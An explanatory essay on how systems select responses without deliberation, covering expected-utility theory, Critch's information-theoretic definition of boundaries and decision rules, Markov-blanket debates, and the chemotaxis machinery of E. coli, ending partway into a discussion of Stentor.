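# Non-rational decision processes: choice and action without deliberation

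## What deliberation is, and what it would be to decide without it

In a non-rational decision process, a system settles on a response without comparing the consequences of its options. A thermostat, for example, switches on the heating when the room gets cold. Someone leaving for a long walk may instead stop at the door to decide whether to take an umbrella. She considers both taking it and leaving it, how likely rain is, and how much she would mind getting wet. The walker and the thermostat could each have acted differently, and both respond in a way that suits the circumstances, but only the walker does so by considering alternatives.

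Many systems, including single cells, ant colonies and parts of the human brain, are more like the thermostat than the walker in this respect. People disagree about whether the word "decision" applies to what these systems do. The underlying factual question is how much of what deliberation achieves a system can achieve without it, and whether that includes changing its own organisation.

### The rational agent

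The usual standard of comparison is the rational agent, an idealised chooser that has beliefs and preferences and takes the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains the idea with the umbrella. The walker has two acts open to her, taking it or leaving it. Two states of the world lie outside her control, rain and no rain. Act and state together fix an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how strongly she prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act:

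EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

With a 60% chance of rain the sums come out as follows.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

So she should take it. Now suppose she minds getting wet less, and the utilities are 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. A rational agent therefore needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just which it prefers. For each possible act, it also needs a probability for each outcome, supposing it performs that act. An agent with these probabilities has a world model, which is an internal representation it can use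 to predict the consequences of an action before anyone takes it.

None of this describes a process. The encyclopedia presents expected utility chiefly as a theory of how people should choose, and notes that economists often use it to predict choices even where it may misdescribe the psychological mechanism. A system can behave as the theory predicts without calculating expected utilities. The theory also doesn't settle where it applies. *Arguments about MEU*, a chapter on the rule of maximising expected utility, warns that one must take some care over what counts as a decision before treating the rule as a theory of decision.

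The theory also takes the walker's ends as given, since the utilities are inputs. Aristotle held that deliberation is always about means, a claim that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* traces to the *Nicomachean Ethics*. If he was right, a thermostat falls short of deliberation because of how it gets from the end to the response, not merely because somebody else chose the temperature.

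### Proposing, promoting, acting

Oliver Sourbut, an AI researcher, divides that passage into three steps. A system proposes when it generates one or more candidate actions from its present state. It promotes when it weights the candidates, raising some and lowering others by some criterion. It acts when it turns the weighted candidates into activity in the world. For the walker, the candidates are taking the umbrella and leaving it, the weights are 5 and 4, and the activity is picking it up. On this account, a system deliberates when it generates more than one option, evaluates the options against each other, and acts on the result.

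The scheme covers more than a person thinking. The weights can follow any criterion, and a sorting procedure that never scores candidates individually would still count. The last step does not have to pick a single winner. Sourbut's own example is natural selection, in which mutation produces variants, survival and reproduction weight them, and the population shifts towards the fitter ones while keeping many of the others. This is deliberation by his definition because the process compares several options, but nothing in it predicts how a variant will do before the variant lives or dies. Comparing options and foreseeing outcomes are therefore separate abilities, though the rational agent has both.

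When a system proposes only one candidate, the middle step makes no difference. Sourbut calls this limiting case a reaction. Examples include a Venus flytrap snapping shut, an animal flinching from intense heat, and a thermostat adjusting the heating without considering alternatives. Most such systems survive reacting and can react again in the same way, and a reaction that repeats like this amounts to a control system.

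Reactions can be effective. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, computes the direction in which the network's error falls most steeply and takes a step that way. Each step involves one proposal and no comparison. Under the right conditions, many such steps can match the results of natural selection with far fewer resources, because each proposal is well directed, while mutations are almost undirected. Sourbut infers that good proposals matter at least as much as good evaluation. He describes the analysis as speculative and gives no measurements for it, but the comparison still undermines the assumption that a system must perform badly if it doesn't consider alternatives.

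Sourbut admits that if a single candidate is enough, nearly everything fits the scheme, even a rock, which has only one candidate action. He accepts this, and still finds the scheme useful because it separates proper deliberators from reactions. It also lets us ask where an interesting reaction came from and which deliberation it approximates.

The rock is a more serious problem for a wide definition of "decision". If the definition requires only a response to circumstances, it includes rusting iron as well as the thermostat, and we learn nothing about a thing by calling it a decider. The definition needs a further condition that the rock doesn't meet, but that condition can't be the comparison of outcomes, because the definition would then no longer be wide.

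### Measurement, norm, selection

In *Grounding cognition*, Bechtel and Bich (2021) offer roughly the right kind of condition for what counts as a decision. They divide a living thing's machinery into production mechanisms, which do work such as building proteins or propelling the cell, and control mechanisms, which adjust when and how the production mechanisms run. On their account, a decision occurs when a control mechanism takes a measurement, applies a norm to it, and so selects how a production mechanism will operate.

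Their smallest example is an allosteric enzyme, a protein with two binding sites. When a molecule binds to the sensory site, the protein changes shape, which alters the rate at which the other site catalyses a reaction. The binding is the measurement and the new rate is the selection. The norm is the protein's structure, which determines the rate that follows each input, and the enzyme neither represents this norm nor chose it.

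Bechtel and Bich answer the objection that this is ordinary chemistry and that "norm" is a theorist's gloss. The organism builds and repairs the enzyme, and the enzyme's control over the reaction helps keep the organism alive, so a given rate can be right or wrong for the organism. No response is right or wrong for a rock, because it has no measuring part distinct from the part that responds, and it does not maintain itself by responding one way rather than another.

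The account is looser than it first appears, though. Later in the paper, the definition expands to require a system that faces alternative modes of operation, integrates information from multiple sources, evaluates the alternatives and selects one. An enzyme with a single sensory site hardly seems to meet that definition. Evaluation here also means only that the control mechanism sorts inputs into classes and its structure ties each class to a response, so the outcomes of the alternatives play no part in the selection. Bechtel and Bich more or less grant this at the end, when they say that some organisms go beyond bacteria by projecting the possible outcomes of possible actions. They are describing decisions in the wide sense, as selections that the system itself makes under some standard, whereas the narrow sense covers only selections reached by deliberation or intention.

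Researchers have found internal models in bacteria. Some cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, have a clock made of three proteins. One protein gains and loses phosphate groups at two sites in a fixed order every 24 hours, so its chemical state corresponds to the time of day and helps to determine which genes the cell expresses. In constant light, lineages of these bacteria kept up the rhythm for two weeks, the longest period that researchers measured. The clock is a model of something outside the cell, but it lacks the information that expected utility requires of a world model, which is what would happen if the cell did one thing rather than another.

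### Non-rational and irrational

Selection means settling on one of several responses a system could produce, whether by deliberation or by some other mechanism. A subsystem is a part of a larger system, as a thermostat is part of a heating system. It is unintelligent if it neither represents the outcomes of its options nor compares them. The term describes only the part, so an intelligent chess player can have unintelligent enzymes.

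Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own organisation so that it later responds by a different decision rule. A decision rule is a function from the system's present inner state, actions and perceptions to its next inner state and actions. A system can change its inner state without changing its rule. The metal in a thermostat, for example, bends and straightens all day under the same rule.

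"Non-rational" differs from "irrational". *Expected Comparative Utility Theory* quotes a definition from Kolodny and Brunero, by which a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she "adopts suitable means to her ends". A walker who puts the chance of rain at 60%, has the utilities in the table, and still leaves the umbrella behind is irrational. She has fallen short of her own standard, because her reasoning either went wrong or failed to move her. A thermostat that fires the boiler in a heatwave is broken but not irrational, since it does not reason even when it works. Non-rational processes can also produce the response that a rational agent would have chosen, so the label does not imply a poor result.

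### Four questions, with the thermostat as a model

An old-fashioned household thermostat contains a strip of two metals rolled into a coil. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the coil turns as the room's temperature changes. When the room cools far enough, the moving end of the coil touches a fixed contact, closing a circuit that opens the heater's gas valve. A small magnet holds the contact shut until the room has warmed by several degrees, which stops the heater from switching on and off rapidly.

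We can easily describe all this in mental terms, and McCarthy (1979) defends doing so in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He argues that ascribing beliefs to a machine, even one as simple as a thermostat, is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. Three beliefs would be enough for the thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. McCarthy adds that ascription is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, but most useful when we know little of the structure.

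He also proposes a test for deliberate action: an output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. If the temperature setting counts as an intention, the thermostat passes, because a lower setting would have left the heating off. Yet it has compared nothing. McCarthy's test picks out outputs that depend on a goal, and a reaction can depend on a goal as well as a deliberation can. To tell the two apart one has to ask about the mechanism, and four questions cover most of what matters:

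1. What selects the response?
2. Does the selection track consequences?
3. Does the part act, or the whole?
4. Does the system change its own rule?

In the thermostat, the position of the coil relative to the contact selects between two responses, heating on and heating off. Temperature alone does not always determine which, because the magnet creates a band of a few degrees in which the heating stays on or off, whichever it already was. But the temperature and the present state of the contact together leave only one response, and the device never compares the two.

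A thermostat responds to the effects of its action only after they occur. The boiler heats the room, the warm air turns the thermostat's coil, and the circuit opens. This feedback works only while conditions match what the installer assumed. If an electrician wires the thermostat to a cooler by mistake, the room gets colder, the circuit stays closed, and the cooler runs indefinitely. A rational agent with the goal of warming the room and a correct belief about the wiring would switch the cooler off.

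Some thermostats turn the boiler off slightly before the room reaches the set temperature. A tiny heating element warms the thermostat's coil while the boiler is running, so the contacts open early, and the heat left in the system warms the room the rest of the way. The thermostat responds only to the warmth of its coil, but it can appear to make a forecast because an engineer made one when designing it.

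A coil on a bench can turn but cannot warm anything, and a boiler with no thermostat burns whatever the room's temperature. Only the loop of coil, boiler and air holds a temperature, and no part of the loop represents the whole. Bechtel and Bich's account would also ask where the standard comes from. An enzyme's norm comes from the organism it helps to sustain. The thermostat's setting comes from a householder, and keeping the room at 20 degrees does nothing to build or repair the thermostat.

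The thermostat does not change its own rule. A person changes it by sliding the lever from 18 degrees to 21, and the manufacturer changed it by adjusting the fixed contact. Years of switching may wear the contacts and shift the temperature at which they close, which would be a change of rule caused by the system's own activity. This is a borderline case, but it does not count as self-modification because nothing in the thermostat regulates the wear.

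## A formal definition under which a paramecium makes decisions

A paramecium is a single-celled pond creature that swims by beating the fine hairs (cilia) on its surface. It has no nervous system, yet it makes decisions under the definition that the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). Critch wanted an account of living systems that would cover cells, people and nations, partly because he thinks several problems in AI safety depend on where a system's boundary lies.

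On his account, a living system is a part of the world with an interior and a boundary. The boundary approximately separates the interior from everything outside, so that influence passes between them only through the boundary. Some features of the boundary carry influence outwards and others carry it inwards. The boundary and interior together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all these properties, including the process itself.

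Critch gives the example of two paramecia, Alex and Bailey. Part of Alex's decision rule is to open its membrane and exchange DNA with Bailey. If Bailey's rule leads it to open its membrane too, the exchange crosses both boundaries without violating either.

### Boundary and rule

Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the present state fixes the probabilities for the next one and the past adds nothing further. He splits each state into four parts. For a paramecium they might be these:

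| Part | What belongs to it | In a paramecium |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, E | everything outside | the pond |
| Passive boundary, P | boundary features that the environment mainly controls: perceptions | receptors in the membrane |
| Active boundary, A | boundary features that the interior mainly controls: actions | the beating cilia |
| Interior, V (for "viscera") | everything inside | the contents of the cell |

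The four parts describe the whole world in full detail, with nothing counted twice. They are not a simplified picture inside the paramecium.

With a perfect boundary, the pond could affect the cell's interior only by first affecting the receptors, and the interior could affect the pond only by first moving the cilia. Critch measures how far a real boundary falls short with mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

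Infiltration at time t = I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration at time t = I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

The vertical bar means "given". Infiltration is how much the state of the pond adds to a prediction of the cell's next interior and action, for someone who already knows its present interior, action and perception. Exfiltration is how much the cell's interior adds to a prediction of the receptors and the pond, for someone who already knows everything else. Critch then combines the values across time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum.

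In this notation, a decision rule takes the present (V, A, P) and returns a probability distribution over the next (V, A). Because the environment is not an input, describing a system by such a rule assumes that the environment affects the system only through perception. This is exactly true only when infiltration is zero.

The definition does not specify how the system gets from inputs to outputs. Critch mentions a rule that updates beliefs and approximately maximises expected utility, but he thinks a rule would more realistically satisfice, which means picking something good enough. Only the form of the rule matters to him, so deliberation and what Sourbut calls a reaction both qualify.

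### A one-bit organism

In the simplest illustration, each part is a single bit. The water is clean (E = 0) or toxic (E = 1), determined by a fair coin flip at each step. The sensor P takes the water's value from one step earlier, and the interior V stores the sensor's previous reading. The cilia beat forwards (A = 0) or backwards (A = 1), and they beat backwards only after two toxic readings in a row. Their current direction doesn't affect what happens next, so the rule fits in a four-row table.

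| Interior now | Perception now | Next interior | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (forwards) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (forwards) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (forwards) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (backwards) |

Infiltration is zero here. The table already determines the next interior and action, so knowing the present state of the water doesn't improve the prediction.

Now let the membrane leak, so that the next interior ignores the sensor and matches the present water with probability 0.6. Someone who knows only V, A and P can do no better than guess at the next interior, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Someone who also knows the water faces odds of 60 to 40, and the uncertainty is

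−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits.

Infiltration is the difference, about 0.03 bits. If the interior always matches the water, knowing the water's state removes all uncertainty about the interior, so infiltration is 1 bit.

### How well the rule fits

No decision rule fits the leaky organism exactly, because no decision rule takes the water as an input. Critch calls this mismatch description error. One measure he suggests is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra surprise, in bits, from predicting with the rule instead of the true probabilities. The best rule for the leaky organism gives even odds for the next interior, and its error is about 0.03 bits, the same as the infiltration. When states are weighted by how often they occur, the smallest KL error that any rule can achieve always equals the infiltration. A leaky boundary therefore limits how well anyone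 can describe the system as a decider.

Critch stresses that description error measures how well the rule predicts the system, not how well the system chooses. An organism that always swims towards toxin could have a description error of zero. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a later post that applies the idea, also treats the rule as a descriptive model, judged by how well it fits the data.

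Under Critch's definition, a bad choice matters only through its effect on the boundary. The rule must keep fitting over a stretch of time, so the system must not act in ways that soon make the rule false. Suppose that toxic water dissolves the organism's membrane if the organism stays in it too long. A rule of never reversing describes a reckless organism perfectly until the membrane dissolves. After that, the water determines the interior directly, and the rule fails. If an organism reverses in time, its membrane survives and its rule continues to fit.

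Critch admits that the requirement is somewhat circular, since a system's way of deciding must produce decisions that help keep that way of deciding going. He defends it by pointing out that systems which perpetuate themselves last longer and so become more common. The organism's responses track consequences in a weak sense, because rules with fatal consequences disappear. The organism need not predict anything for this to happen. Critch defines a matching "situation rule" for the environment, and the organism has a niche only while that rule keeps holding too.

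### The interior as an output

The rule returns the next interior along with the next action, so every decision in Critch's sense also partly determines what the decider becomes. The toy organism changes itself in this way when it stores a reading. When V = 0, its cilia go forwards whatever the sensor reads, and when V = 1, they reverse on a toxic reading, so changing V changes how the organism responds. A brain does something similar on a larger scale when it strengthens a connection, and the formalism does not distinguish such rewiring from ordinary memory.

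That makes it less informative about self-modification than it first appears. The interior includes all the machinery inside the system, and the full rule covers every state that machinery could be in, so the rule stays the same when the machinery changes. We can say that a system has changed its own rule only after marking off part of the interior as its organisation and treating the rest as temporary state, and Critch doesn't say how to do that.

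His survival requirement also limits how much a system may change. A system that rewires itself so thoroughly that its rule no longer describes it has not survived in his sense, even if it is still alive. Metamorphosis therefore counts as a kind of death for a caterpillar unless one can find a rule broad enough to cover the butterfly too.

### Organisms that minimise surprise

Critch avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic, even when it is meaningful to say they have preferences. For a similar reason, he departs from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, although it divides up the world in almost the same way.

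Active inference starts from the Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes what is inside it statistically independent of what is outside: once one knows the blanket, the outside gives no further information about the inside. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, divide the blanket into sensory and active states, which correspond to Critch's P and A. They then claim that any system with a blanket tends to minimise its free energy:

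free energy = surprise + KL(beliefs ‖ true posterior)

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of the system's sensory and active states under its model. The second term measures how far the beliefs implicit in the system's internal states are from the best estimate of what is outside, given the blanket. This term can't be negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. A system can shrink the second term by changing its internal states, which the theory treats as perception. It can also reduce surprise by changing its active states, which is action.

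This is broad enough to cover two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam. The clocks fall into step because each one's swing moves the beam, and the beam moves the other clock. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as a Markov blanket and describe the clocks as inferring each other's motion. To avoid calling a clock autonomous, they distinguish this "mere" active inference from an "adaptive" kind, in which a system models the future results of its possible actions and selects the one with the lowest expected free energy.

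Adaptive active inference is deliberation, and Kirchhoff and colleagues attribute it to biological systems in general because organisms monitor and correct disturbances to their internal balance. This argument fails because a thermostat also corrects disturbances, without comparing possible futures. Their own example is a species that avoids riverbanks because earlier members drowned and natural selection left the survivors' descendants with a suitable "prior". In that example, natural selection has already selected among the options, and the living animal may simply react to the sight of water.

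Critch makes three objections to the version of the theory in a 2022 book by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. Many organisms satisfice rather than optimise. Organisms can bargain with one another to save energy for other goals. And real organisms probably exist because they tend to keep themselves functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise.

The point about satisficing is the most persuasive, because an organism only has to do well enough to survive. The point about energy doesn't seem to apply, because free energy in this theory is a quantity from information theory, not fuel that an organism could save. The disagreement about surprise is smaller than it sounds, because Kirchhoff and colleagues themselves equate minimising surprise with gathering evidence for one's own existence. But only Critch's definition allows a paramecium to make decisions without optimising anything.

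The two boundaries also differ in what they must separate. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind Markov blankets to networks without loops or time, whereas an organism and its surroundings continually act on each other. Suppose a paramecium's interior still bears traces of a toxin it met a minute ago, and the toxin is still nearby but not touching its receptors. Inside and outside are then correlated even given the boundary's present state, so the boundary is not a Markov blanket at that moment. Critch's infiltration can still be zero, because it measures only the pond's direct effect on the cell's next state.

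### Rocks and flames

A definition that picks out deciders should exclude rocks. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, a post from the MATS research programme in AI safety, presents rocks as a problem for blankets in general, since a rock has a clear boundary that outlasts most living things. The post considers requiring a moderate exchange of information with the outside, which would exclude rocks (too little exchange) and random noise (too much), but finds this requirement too simple.

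Critch's equations have the same problem with a rock. The rule "stay as you are" describes a rock very well, infiltration is close to zero, and the rule will probably still hold next century. The rock's surface also gives off heat from the interior, which is an outward influence of sorts and weakens the objection that a rock has no real actions.

A reader of the post replies that a rock's boundary is not so robust, because a hammer blow destroys it, while a person struck by the same hammer is injured but survives, because people act to keep their internal states within bounds. Critch's informal definition requires that the decision-making process perpetuate the boundary, and the hammer example suggests a stricter reading of that requirement. If it means that the boundary would have failed under a different process, the rock is excluded, much as it is on Bechtel and Bich's account. Critch's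 formal condition is weaker. It requires only that the system not destroy the fit of its own rule, so a rock lying still meets it.

A candle flame is harder to exclude. Its heat melts the wax, the vapour feeds the flame, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen, so the process sustains itself. Its boundary is poor, though, and how poor depends on the time step. Over a millisecond, a draught has to disturb the edge of the flame before it reaches the middle. Over a second, it can cross both, so the state of the room at one step directly affects the interior at the next. Critch says one could add a parameter for the size of the time step but doubts it is crucial. It may well be crucial for a flame, especially as he sets no limit on how much infiltration a boundary may have.

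### Which histories count

Another limitation is that infiltration depends on a probability distribution over histories of the world, and Critch's measures don't account for hammers unless that distribution includes them. If the leakiest toy organism, whose interior always copies the water, is placed in water that is always toxic, infiltration falls from 1 bit to zero even though the membrane is just as leaky. This happens because the water's state is already certain, so learning it removes no uncertainty.

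If there were one correct distribution over the world's histories, it would settle in principle whether a pattern counts as a living system. But anyone who applies the definition to a simulated world has to choose a distribution, and the same pattern can count as a living system under one choice and not under another. One could instead say that there is a leak if changing the water while holding V, A and P fixed changes the next interior. This test finds the leak even in water that would otherwise always be toxic. Critch draws his boundary with causal diagrams, which suit such a test, but his formulas measure only information.

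### Garrabrant's objections

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, liked the definition but objected to several of its details. He particularly liked that it specifies directions of influence. He had been thinking of a boundary as screening off the inside from the outside, a relation that stays the same if the two are swapped.

Garrabrant's main doubt concerned the split into active and passive parts, because both sides of a boundary, or neither, seem to control some of its features. He suggested defining the active part as the smallest part that contains all the information flowing from the interior, and the perceptive part as the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment, and allowing the two to overlap. Critch replied that his own definition requires only that each part be "primarily controlled" by one side. Each feature could go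 to whichever side has more control over it, as measured by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant accepted that this splits the boundary cleanly but doubted that the resulting categories are natural.

Garrabrant (2022), in *Boundaries vs Frames*, also objected to thinking of a boundary as a set of physical things. He contrasts dividing the world's objects into those inside and those outside with factoring the world's possible states into independent features. Dividing up objects works for a cell but not for a gene, a meme or an algorithm, which is not any particular collection of atoms. Critch agreed with the distinction but wanted to keep the word "boundary" for both, since he means his concept to cover social boundaries as well, and Garrabrant accepted this. Garrabrant also distrusts any model in which an agent persists along a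 single line of time, as Critch's does, but he has no replacement.

### Organisms that move

Because a paramecium turns when it meets something harmful, its boundary is hard to find in a physical description of the pond. Abram Demski makes this argument in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) and credits it to Sam Eisenstat. In a causal model with one variable for each small region of space at each moment, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables. If the cell sits still or drifts along a predictable path, one can pick out the regions its membrane will occupy. But if it turns left or right depending on what it meets, no fixed set of regions contains the whole cell and nothing else. Observing which way it turns doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the model before anyone learns the values of its variables. One could build a model with a variable for "the cell, wherever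 it is", but that requires having already found the cell without using a blanket.

John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. He argued that any variable that makes inside and outside independent can serve as a blanket, even a complicated function of the whole physical state, such as the temperature of the cell's surface wherever that surface happens to be. Demski largely conceded, adding a note to his post that he had wrongly assumed a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of the idea lacks a way to specify where the agent is.

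Critch already defines his boundary as a function of the complete state of the world, so the original argument does not refute him. But Demski pointed out that this definition may make it hard to tell actions from perceptions. Critch needs causal directions to do that, and a variable computed from the whole state of the pond has no obvious place in a causal diagram.

*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), a later attempt to find agents in raw data, treats movement as a solvable problem. It proposes looking for quantities that stay constant as the agent moves, perhaps with machine-learning methods that group data into objects. It also acknowledges that all real boundaries leak, and that the only true physical blanket is the light cone, the limit that the speed of light sets on which events can affect which.

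If no boundary is perfect, a system can have more or less of one. One reader of Critch's post asked at what age a baby has acquired a boundary, given that it starts as part of its mother, and how to describe the boundary of someone who is slowly dying. In *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, Possati (2025) treats blankets as a matter of degree instead of assuming that they are either present or absent. He assigns every point in space a number from 0 to 1 for how nearly independent inside and outside are, given the local blanket. Being a decider would then also be a matter of degree on Critch's definition, because even the best decision rule fits less well when the boundary is leakier.

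## Single cells that select their next movement

Critch's definition allows a cell to make decisions but does not specify how the cell gets from perception to action. Biologists have traced nearly every step of that process in *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. *E. coli* has no brain and cannot steer, but it swims towards food, a behaviour known as chemotaxis.

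### Runs and tumbles

The bacterium *E. coli* alternates between running and tumbling. In a run, it swims roughly straight for about a second. In a tumble, which lasts about a tenth of a second, it jerks about on the spot and ends up facing a new, largely random direction. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, found that the typical cell spent about 89% of its time running. The cell gradually moves towards food because runs that happen to lead towards it last longer than runs that lead away.

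Selecting a movement requires some sign of whether conditions are improving. *E. coli* gets this by comparing the concentration of food now with the concentration a little earlier on its path. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) explains that the cell can't compare the food at its front and back because it is so small that random jostling turns it round before it could measure such a slight difference.

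The signal passes from the food to the motor in three steps:

1. Receptors in the membrane bind food molecules. Huang, Bich and Bechtel (2021), in *Model Organisms for Studying Decision-Making*, count five types, clustered at one end of the cell. A receptor that binds food tends to switch off CheA, an enzyme attached to it.
2. When CheA is active, it adds phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. Another protein, CheZ, removes them, so the signal fades soon after CheA goes quiet.
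3. CheY with phosphate attached binds to the motors that turn the cell's flagella, the long filaments that propel it. A motor normally turns anticlockwise, which produces a run. Bound CheY makes it more likely to turn clockwise, which produces a tumble.

More food therefore means less active CheA, less phosphate on CheY and a longer run.

### Memory in the receptors

With only these parts, a cell in a rich broth would hardly ever tumble, whichever way it swam. Two further enzymes prevent this by adjusting the receptors. CheR attaches methyl groups, which are small chemical tags, and CheB removes them. The more methyl groups a receptor carries, the more strongly it activates CheA at a given concentration of food. A simple equation describes how methylation changes:

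dm/dt = k (a₀ − a)

Here m is the average number of methyl groups on a receptor, a is the activity of CheA on a scale from 0 to 1, a₀ is the set activity, and k determines how fast the enzymes work. Methylation rises when activity is below a₀ and falls when activity is above it, which pushes activity back toward a₀.

Mattingly and colleagues measured this process in 442 cells stuck to glass. They bathed the cells in methyl-aspartate, a chemical that acts on the same receptors as the food aspartate, then raised its concentration by 10%. They tracked CheA's activity using fluorescent tags on CheY and CheZ. In the best-fit curve for a typical cell, activity drops by 1.73 × ln 1.1, or about 0.16, then recovers with a time constant of 9.9 seconds. The numbers below assume a set activity of 0.40, a value chosen here for illustration.

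| Time | Concentration (micromolar) | CheA activity | Gap from set activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Just after | 110 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 10 seconds | 110 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 20 seconds | 110 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 30 seconds | 110 | 0.39 | 0.01 |

When the attractant concentration rises by 10%, CheA at first becomes much less active than usual, so a swimming cell would be likely to continue its run. Methylation then closes about a tenth of the remaining gap in activity each second. After half a minute, the cell tumbles almost as often as before, even though the concentration is still 10% higher. A cell swimming up a gradient keeps encountering small rises in concentration, which hold CheA slightly below its usual activity for as long as the cell is moving up the gradient.

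Methylation works as a memory because each concentration has its own resting level of methylation, which the enzymes take several seconds to reach. The receptors' current methylation therefore reflects the concentrations the cell has recently encountered, especially the latest. This memory lasts longer than a typical run, so the cell compares the current concentration with its average over several runs.

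The same methyl groups also change the cell's sensitivity. If the concentration drops back to 100 after the half-minute in the table, activity jumps to about 0.56, compared with 0.40 at the same concentration before the rise. The cell responds differently to the same surroundings because its enzymes have altered its receptors. According to Huang and colleagues, the receptors can adapt in this way to concentrations across five orders of magnitude.

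### Accuracy without fine tuning

One might expect such an accurate return to the set activity to require carefully matched amounts of each enzyme. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, showed that it need not. In a simplified version of their model, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate r, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate b × a. Then

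dm/dt = r − ba = b (r/b − a),

which is the equation above with a set activity of r/b. The concentration of food doesn't appear in it. Whatever the concentration, methylation stops changing only when activity has returned to r/b.

For example, if r is 0.04 and b is 0.10, the set activity is 0.40. In a cell with 25% more CheB, b is 0.125 and the set activity is 0.32. This cell tumbles less often than the first cell, but it returns to its set activity just as accurately after any change in food. The argument fails only when the receptors have no free sites left to methylate or no methyl groups left to remove.

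Two years later, Alon, Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested the prediction by varying the amounts of these proteins in living cells. The usual tumbling rate and the time taken to adapt changed a great deal, but the accuracy of adaptation did not. Engineers use the same arrangement in machines and call it integral control, because the adjustment (here, methylation) is a running total of past errors. It lets the cell adapt accurately without any part of the cell calculating how many methyl groups a given concentration needs.

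### A hundredth of a bit per second

A cell would need about one bit of information per run, or roughly one bit per second, to determine before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. Mattingly and colleagues estimated how much it gets by combining CheA's response to changes in concentration, the random fluctuations in CheA's activity, and the changes a cell encounters as it swims. In gradients where the concentration varies over millimetres to centimetres, CheA's activity carries only about 0.01 bits per second about whether conditions are improving. With 0.01 bits of information about a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, a person would answer correctly about 56% of the time.

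They also derived the greatest speed at which a cell could climb a gradient with a given amount of information:

v/v₀ ≤ F √( ln 2 × I / 12D )

Here v is the cell's average speed up the gradient, v₀ is its swimming speed, I is the information rate, and D measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell. F depends on the cell's pattern of running and tumbling and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. The maximum climbing speed scales with the square root of I, so a cell with a hundredth of the information can still climb at up to a tenth of the speed. At 0.01 bits per second, the limit is about 6% of the cell's swimming speed.

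*E. coli* makes fairly good use of very poor information. When Mattingly and colleagues tracked cells in real gradients, the cells climbed at about 66% of the maximum speed that their information allowed. By the formula for that maximum, a cell that used its information perfectly could have climbed as fast with about 44% as much information.

The cell takes in only a small share of the information available in its surroundings. Berg and Purcell argued in 1977 that bacteria sense chemicals about as accurately as physics allows, given that molecules reach the cell at random. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated that limit for aspartate and found that the typical cell gets about 1% of the available information in very shallow gradients. Most of the loss comes from random fluctuations inside the cell's signalling system. The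 share rises to about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered, but only because perfect counting helps less when the signal is strong.

Endres finds the work compelling but notes that it relies mainly on information theory rather than independent simulations of the cell's chemistry. He also suggests the cell may not need more information. In simulations, an ideal cell that used every arriving molecule climbed only a few times faster. Noise may even help in patchy surroundings by producing occasional long runs that carry the cell to new places. Mattingly and colleagues suggest other explanations, including the extra energy a better sensor might need and the need to detect many chemicals over a wide range of concentrations. None of these explanations has yet been confirmed, so the 1% figure is not evidence that the cell is badly designed.

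### Stentor's repertoire

*E. coli* has only two movements, but some single cells have more. One is *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism that anchors itself to underwater surfaces and feeds on bacteria and other small prey. *Switching of behavioral modes and their modulation by a geometrical cue*, a study of one *Stentor* species, gives a length of half a millimetre to a millimetre.

At the start of the twentieth century, the behaviour of the single-celled *Stentor roeselii* figured in a dispute about how simple such organisms are. As *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* recounts, the physiologist Jacques Loeb explained much of their movement by tropisms, in which a force such as light or gravity acts unevenly on the organism and draws it closer or drives it away. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings looked instead for mechanisms inside the organism that connect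 sensing with movement. He reported that *S. roeselii* responded to repeated irritation with a series of different actions. A tropism doesn't easily explain this, because the irritant stays the same while the response changes.

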